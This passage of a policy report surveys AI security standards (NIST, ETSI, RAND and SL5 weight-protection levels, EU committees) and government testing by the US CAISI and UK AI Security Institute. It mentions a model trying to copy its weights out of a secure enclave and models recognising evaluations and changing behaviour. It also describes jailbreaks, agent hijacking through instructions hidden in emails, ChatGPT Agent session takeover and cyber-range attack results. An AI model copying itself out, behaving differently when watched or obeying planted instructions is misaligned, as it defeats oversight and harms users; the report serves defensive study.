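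In a more detailed project, NIST plans control overlays for five uses of AI. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, which contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive command. The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant to a standards body. NIST (2025) suggested linking that overlay's controls to both SP 800-218A and the draft guide on misuse, so a single document could address both meanings of AI cybersecurity.

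But the developers' overlay is last on the list. NIST started with the one for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it released only an annotated outline. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, shows no further news until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed the project's name.

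The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a baseline specification for AI security in April 2025, based partly on a British government code of practice, and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has more specific provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, the standard requires developers to test the security of every model they release, but only recommends that they use independent testers.

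The ETSI standard covers model weights very briefly. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". This may be enough for a company that adds a small chatbot to its website. But if a foreign intelligence service wants to steal a developer's model, almost any level of protection could count as proportionate, depending on who judges.

#### RAND's five security levels

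The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, takes a more useful approach, which is to start from the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees.
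- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the research. They estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method and suggested security measures for each level. These are preliminary benchmarks, not a standard that a company can certify against.

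A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on NIST's catalogue for this one narrow purpose. NIST has not yet produced an overlay for developers in general. The contributors named in the draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

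Even perfect weight security would not fully protect the methods developers use to build better models, which a rival might also want. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed five further levels for protecting these methods. An employee can give away some of them in a short conversation, which no limit on copying files would prevent.

### Turning "protect the weights from theft" into tests

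An assessor could not test a requirement such as "Developers shall protect model weights from theft," because it does not specify what kind of thief to guard against or how much protection is enough.

The body could begin by choosing level 5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at this level as equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who may spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The body would also have to define what the developer is protecting, which should include every backup and compressed copy, because stealing any one of them would be enough.

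The central measure in the draft is a limit on how fast data can leave. The developer keeps the weights in an isolated group of machines in one building, which the draft calls a "weight enclave". Hardware at its boundary restricts outgoing data to a fixed rate. A model's weights are enormous and its answers are short, so a suitable limit lets the answers out but makes copying the weights extremely slow:

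time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. If the body wanted a theft to take at least a year, the limit would be 10¹² ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷), or about 32,000 bytes a second.

This is a severe restriction. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the enclave could send out only 8,000 tokens a second, which is enough for 160 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest some ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. But a thief could also save capacity by storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model only slightly worse and would cut the time needed to steal it to six months. The body should therefore base the limit on the smallest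 version of the model that still works well.

The limit would not work for a model sold to the public. If a million people each received 50 tokens a second, normal traffic would be 200 million bytes a second, and a thief with that much capacity could copy the whole model in less than an hour and a half. The draft is intended for a company that uses its most advanced models internally to automate AI research, and it forbids any connection to outside networks. For a commercial chatbot, the body would have to accept a lower security level or find other protections.

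The table turns the draft's main measures into tests. The measures come from Thiergart and colleagues, and the tests and failing results are examples of what a standards body could add.

| Requirement | What the assessor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits outgoing data to 32,000 bytes a second | Sends data out as fast as possible, then tries to raise the limit from an administrator's account | Any faster rate |
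| The developer can prevent secret copying | Hires hackers to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size as the weights | The hackers get more data out than the limit allows, or staff do not notice the attempt |
| Two authorised people approve every sensitive operation on the weights | Tries to export a file with one person's credentials | The export starts |
| Only tested and digitally signed code runs near the weights | Loads an unsigned program | The program runs |
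| AI chips prevent the computer that hosts them from reading the model | Checks a sample of chips from each delivery | The host reads protected memory |

A developer might fail the last test through no fault of its own. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, cannot enforce memory protection without the host's processor. Chip makers need years to change such features, and developers need years to build secure data centres. A level 5 standard would therefore have to be published long before it took effect. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

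The draft also leaves important numbers to the developer. NIST's catalogue requires organisations to test whether data can escape, but lets them choose how often, and the draft does not set a frequency. A developer that ran the test every five years could claim to comply. The draft also lets each developer set the outgoing limit based on its own judgement of the threat. Choosing these numbers is perhaps the most important work left for a standards body, and companies would argue hardest over them because they determine the cost.

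Passing all five tests would not prove that the weights were safe, since an assessor with a few weeks cannot imitate a billion-dollar operation. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help. They recognise that a model might try to copy itself out of the enclave, and they treat this as a separate insider threat. The draft has no measures specifically for this threat, but many of its defences against foreign states, including the limit on outgoing data, should help.

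### Europe's late AI standards

A large committee is writing detailed AI standards for the European Union, and the work is years late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU, but the committee did not finish most of the standards by then either.

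By October 2026, one standard was ready for use under the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard to support the Act. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work. The rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). European legislators had already postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

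The committee's cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is also late. It went out for public comment in May 2026, more than eight months later than planned, and is due to be published in January 2027. It would be of limited use for a frontier model because it covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, but not the ordinary security of the servers and networks around the model. Other standards deal with conventional attacks, such as stealing an employee's password to copy the model's weights. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October.

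Most drafting times in the table start from the official request or order, but ETSI's starts from its first published specification, so it leaves out earlier work.

| Document | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI baseline | April 2025 | December 2025 | 8 |
| NIST SP 800-218A | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | February 2014 | 12 |
| NIST control overlays | August 2025 | No full draft by October 2026 | More than 14 |
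| EN 18286 (quality management) | May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 |
| prEN 18282 (AI cybersecurity) | May 2023 | Forecast for January 2027 | 44 |

AI developers work much faster than standards bodies. Anthropic released the successors to Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks after it announced that model. At that pace, a company could release about 18 generations of models in the time Europe took to write its quality management standard. Two releases are a small sample, but OpenAI's progress over the whole period gives a similar impression. GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission requested the standard, and OpenAI had just put GPT-5.6 on general sale when CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026.

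International bodies may not be faster. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, want to extend their long-established method for evaluating the security of products to AI. In 2026 their working group was only asking editors to prepare a first working draft (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026). A full ISO standard then needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and ISO (2025) describes a second vote on the final draft with the same threshold.

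Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who has followed the European work closely, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching agreement in a varied committee in which hundreds of experts take part.

### The case for and against consensus

In consensus drafting, a committee revises a text until most of the affected groups can accept it. This is useful partly because the people who run a developer's data centres know what is possible. A government office working alone might limit outgoing data to 32,000 bytes a second without realising how few agents could work under that limit. Companies also tend to use rules they helped to write, as many did with the NIST framework.

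An open committee can include the people its rules are meant to protect. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Consumers would be much less likely to be heard if three AI companies drafted a standard privately and presented it to the White House.

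In practice, companies can afford to send more people to meetings than consumer groups can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of JTC 21's members in early 2025 worked for companies or consultancies. The process can also be hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called on the Commission to make the drafting more open.

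Consensus can also weaken a standard's text. Competitors can agree more easily on "proportionate protections" than on a number, because each company can decide later what the phrase means. The NIST framework avoided a dispute over numbers by letting companies set their own targets.

Europe has tried to develop standards faster by relaxing the usual procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the final vote and save any comments for the next edition. This is faster, but they might publish a standard with flaws they already know about. Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the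 law firm CMS.

The SL5 Task Force's experience suggests that a narrower subject helps more than a shorter procedure. The task force started in March 2025, convened about 100 technical experts along with security executives from the industry, and published a strict first draft a year later. Its standard only has to cover the protection of a few companies' most valuable files, whereas JTC 21 has to write for everything from recruitment software to medical devices. But the task force's draft is voluntary, and if companies could be fined for exceeding its limit on outgoing data, they might fight for a higher one.

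An American body could use consensus for the parts of a standard that change slowly. The rule that two people must approve an export of the weights will probably make as much sense in five years as it does now, so it would still be useful after a year of debate. Cairncross's complaint that rules become obsolete within 48 hours hardly applies to it. The limit on outgoing data has to change with the size of the models, and a small technical group could update it in weeks if the supervising agency approved each change. Limits on how much a model may help an attacker would need the most frequent revision, because help that was rare and dangerous in April may be available from a free model by the end of the year.

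## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor

A limit on how much a model may help an attacker is useful only if someone can measure that help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has tested frontier models since 2024, but it has no legal power to demand access to them.

### An institute inside NIST

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in the week of the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain. Commerce wanted the institute to develop standards for testing the safety and security of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test new systems.

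The department put the institute in NIST. Biden's reporting requirement of the same week gave the institute no right to run its own tests.

Congress provided $10 million in March 2024, and the budget has barely changed since. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Staffing figures are less complete, but the center had about 30 people in May 2026. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so hiring ten would use the whole budget, with no money left for computers.

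### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

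The announcement did not guarantee a minimum number of days for testing, unlike Trump's later order, which offered a 30-day window, and it did not say that a company would have to delay a release if the results were bad. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The institute published results from its first two tests, but the public had no right to see them.

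### The joint tests of late 2024

The US and UK institutes first used this access on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went on sale on 22 October 2024. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published their findings four weeks after launch for Sonnet and about two weeks after launch for o1, so customers who bought access on the first day had only the company's own account of the risks.

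To measure hacking ability, the US institute gave each model 40 publicly available "capture the flag" problems, in which the model has to exploit a security flaw to retrieve a short piece of hidden text. Sonnet solved 13 of them (32.5%), while the best of the older models solved 14. On a separate British set of apprentice-level problems, Sonnet scored 36%, against 29% for the older models. The advance was clearer in the later test, where OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the American problems, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved.

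These scores are now out of date. When CAISI ran the same kind of problems in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%, although the testers had changed some of the settings. The 2024 tests were also short, and both institutes warned that people with more time and better tools might get better results from the models.

The most uncomfortable result for a developer came when the US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks on Sonnet and got past its built-in protections in most cases. Anthropic continued to provide models after the institute published this, which is some evidence that a tester can depend on a company's goodwill without having to keep quiet about the company's faults.

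### Guidance, a consortium and a testing group

While the institute was negotiating access, it also wrote a guide for developers on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guide asks a developer to identify who might misuse a planned model and how, decide how much risk is acceptable, and protect the model from theft. The developer should then measure the risk and release the model only once the risk is under control. After release, it should watch for misuse and publish its findings.

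The second draft of NIST's AI 800-1 added detailed advice on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Marginal risk was the issue in the June 2026 dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak. A finished guide might have given officials and the company a shared way to settle the question, but NIST still called AI 800-1 a draft in August 2025, when it planned its control overlays.

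The institute set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups in February 2024 to provide outside expertise. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, reports that the consortium has more than 280 members. The consortium could advise on methods, but most of its members had no frontier model to test and no access to anyone else's. NIST has since refocused it on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

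In November 2024 the institute brought other agencies into its testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. People who test chatbots do not usually know which details would help somebody build a chemical weapon, and the people who do know often work in secret programmes. The group survived the change of government and had expanded by May 2026. The NSA was therefore working with the center on model tests well before Trump's order put the NSA in charge of its own tests.

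### The change to CAISI in June 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left a few weeks after Trump took office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that a new version of the consortium's agreement no longer contained references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and included a request that members work on reducing ideological bias.

When Lutnick renamed the institute in June, he complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them.

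The tasks listed in the statement changed less than the rhetoric did. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the tests and the work on voluntary standards, and FedScoop concluded at the time that CAISI's main role was more or less the same. The standards for authenticating AI-generated content and the broad interest in AI's effects on society, both part of the 2023 plan, were gone. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks.

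Most of the new work concerned foreign competition. Under the statement, CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and track their adoption. It was also to resist foreign regulation of American technology. A tester that must also promote an industry abroad has a conflict of interest, because a report that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government that wants to restrict it.

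The renaming in autumn 2026 changed even less. The mission list on NIST's page for the renamed center repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still does not mention Executive Order 14409.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first major report on 30 September. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other agencies.

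The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on American models, and they sent phishing emails and stole passwords in simulation.

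Lutnick used the report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This was a sales message, but CAISI's later reports included results that did not support it. In September CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model cost less than the most competitive American alternative on five of seven benchmarks.

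In December 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, but less so in English, where it agreed with 7%.

The table gives a hacking score from each evaluation. The first two rows use Cybench, an older benchmark, and the last two use harder problems that CAISI selected from a training platform at Arizona State University, so only scores in the same row can safely be compared.

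| Chinese model | Report published | Its score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |

#### Measuring the gap in months

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into a single measure of ability. It borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

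p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted the results to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI described the Chinese model as eight months behind.

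DeepSeek's own figures had put its model about level with American models that were two months old. Much of the difference between those figures and CAISI's came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on a public software engineering benchmark, and by 34 points on PortBench, a test CAISI had built and kept private. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the larger gap does not prove that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions, though a developer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favored either country.

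#### The report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open model at its release. It matched a six-month-old American model in overall ability and a four-month-old one in hacking.

One of the new tests, ExploitBench, is closer to real hacking than capture-the-flag problems. The model gets a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the flaw. It must then build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the engine to running code of its own choice. Across 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

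GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that did not state one. A criminal does not have to say why they want an exploit, so a benchmark made only of openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

The report also shows that CAISI had access ordinary customers cannot buy. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters around the models switched off. It needed no permission to test the Chinese models, because it could download them and run them on its own servers. Those results may not hold for the companies' own online services, which can have extra filters.

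### New agreements and three directors

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release and, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), assessments afterwards and joint research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters for a cyber test because a model that refuses a task might still be able to do it, and an attacker who jailbreaks the model would get its full ability.

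MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI could now test models from five of the main American developers, but not from Meta.

The center kept losing its leaders while its access grew. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, then pushed Burns out after four days because of the Anthropic connection, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would be acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

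Few people understand frontier models well enough to run such a center, and many of them have worked for a developer. If a past job at Anthropic rules out candidates during a political dispute with the company, very few qualified people remain.

### CAISI beside the NSA and the Treasury

Trump's June order gave the leading roles to the NSA and the Treasury, although CAISI had seemed likely to gain influence in early May. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that some officials wanted to make government contracts conditional on a review of AI models before release, and that CAISI might do the reviewing.

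A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) released a letter about the pause in which Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

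CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so the pause was not complete. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model, or the instruction may have applied only to models under review. But by November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring more attention and money to the center, whose budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

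In practice CAISI remained involved in the summer's most urgent work, the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. CAISI and the NSA can complement each other if CAISI runs unclassified tests for several kinds of danger and the NSA compares models with secret hacking techniques. But outsiders cannot tell whether the August framework divides the work this way. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September after it sued.

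### Attempts to write the center into law

The center exists at the discretion of the Commerce secretary, so a later secretary could close it. Members of Congress first tried to change this in 2024. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, and a House committee approved a similar bill in September. More than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, urged Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

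The current attempt is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call, it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the organisation the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. An authorisation does not itself provide money, since Congress has to appropriate it separately each year.

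Obernolte is working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine this change with safety rules for frontier models. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which makes it much more contentious than a bill about one small office. Almost everyone on the committee supports giving the center a legal basis, but that could take years if supporters rely on the broader draft.

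### What voluntary testing achieved

The best argument for voluntary testing is its speed. The institute signed agreements with two leading developers within ten months of its creation and tested an unreleased model within two months of signing. A bill requiring the same access might still have been in committee by then.

Companies have also used the results to fix their products. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, they could take control of the computer session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. Companies may be more willing to show CAISI unfinished products because it cannot fine them.

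In 2026 companies kept cooperating with CAISI, but the government weakened it. The White House removed one director within days, gave the main role in cyber testing to the NSA and told CAISI to stop publishing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that such conduct undermines trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI at all. Critics of the voluntary approach had expected that a company would eventually refuse or withdraw access. That could still happen, and a voluntary agreement is least useful when a developer has something to hide.

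The companies' cooperation was also not entirely voluntary. CAISI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls like those on Fable 5, and Lutnick told the two to work together in his 2025 statement. No one has yet tested whether CAISI can get a model from a company that has no reason to fear the rest of the government.

A legal power to demand models would help if a developer refused to provide them, but it would not have prevented the setbacks of 2026, because CAISI already had the models. A law could address those setbacks more directly by requiring the center to publish a summary of each test within a fixed time after a model's release, except for details that would help an attacker. The president could still choose the director but could not lawfully keep the results from the public.

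## The UK AI Security Institute and government testers in other countries

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It does much the same work as CAISI with about eight times the money, and it has kept publishing its results. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand a model, so its record is the best available evidence of how far voluntary testing can go when a government funds it properly.

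### Money, staff and access

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, the month of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

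DSIT allotted the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists technical standards, testing and research among the purposes of the new money. Work on standards could change the institute's role, because so far it has mostly measured what models can do and left others to decide what level of capability is too high.

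According to an advertisement carried by Jobs Radar, most of the institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance on top of the basic salary. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs $1 million a year, about five times the top of that range. The institute can offer influence instead, and in August 2026 its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promoted its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

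Developers provide their models voluntarily. At Bletchley, leading companies and several governments agreed that governments should help test new models before release, and in 2025 the British government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute works closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. These experts may recognise dangers that a company's own staff would miss, which gives developers a reason to take part. An outside test can also make a company's claims about its model more believable.

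### The change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse images.

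The renaming changed the institute's work less than the announcement suggested, as was also the case with the US renaming four months later. The institute kept testing for the same kinds of danger and continued some of its research on wider social effects. In June 2026, for example, it published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks.

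### How a cyber evaluation works

An evaluation starts when a developer hands over a version of its model, often with the safeguards switched off. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days is much less than the 30 days in Trump's June order, but the institute had already spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated network it used. A body that had to prepare its tests after receiving a model would need far longer.

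Testers begin with short capture-the-flag tasks, which CAISI also uses. The British set has four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But short tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a long attack.

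One of the institute's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Testers count individual steps as well as complete attacks, so they can measure a model's progress even when most of its attempts fail. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

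Results vary between attempts, so testers repeat the exercise, but ten attempts still leave a lot to chance. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version finished it in six of ten in May. The apparent doubling could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about 26%. A standards body that set its limit at, say, half of all attempts would need many more than ten attempts to judge a model near the limit fairly.

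The token budget matters as much. In April the institute let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the range. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit, and the institute expected more progress beyond it. A model may therefore fail an attempt only because it ran out of tokens.

Models also often recognise that someone is testing them. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice or action in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

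### The range results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it could not finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial machinery. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May the newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that this was the version Anthropic gave its partners.

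OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute attributes such results partly to general improvements in programming and in working without help, not to special training in hacking. If so, a rule cannot safely exempt a model just because its developer never meant it to hack.

These ranges were easy targets in some ways, because they had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore built a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately included for models to find.

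The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no password. The testers gave it only the objective of recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account for the research computers.

| Month of report | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
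| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

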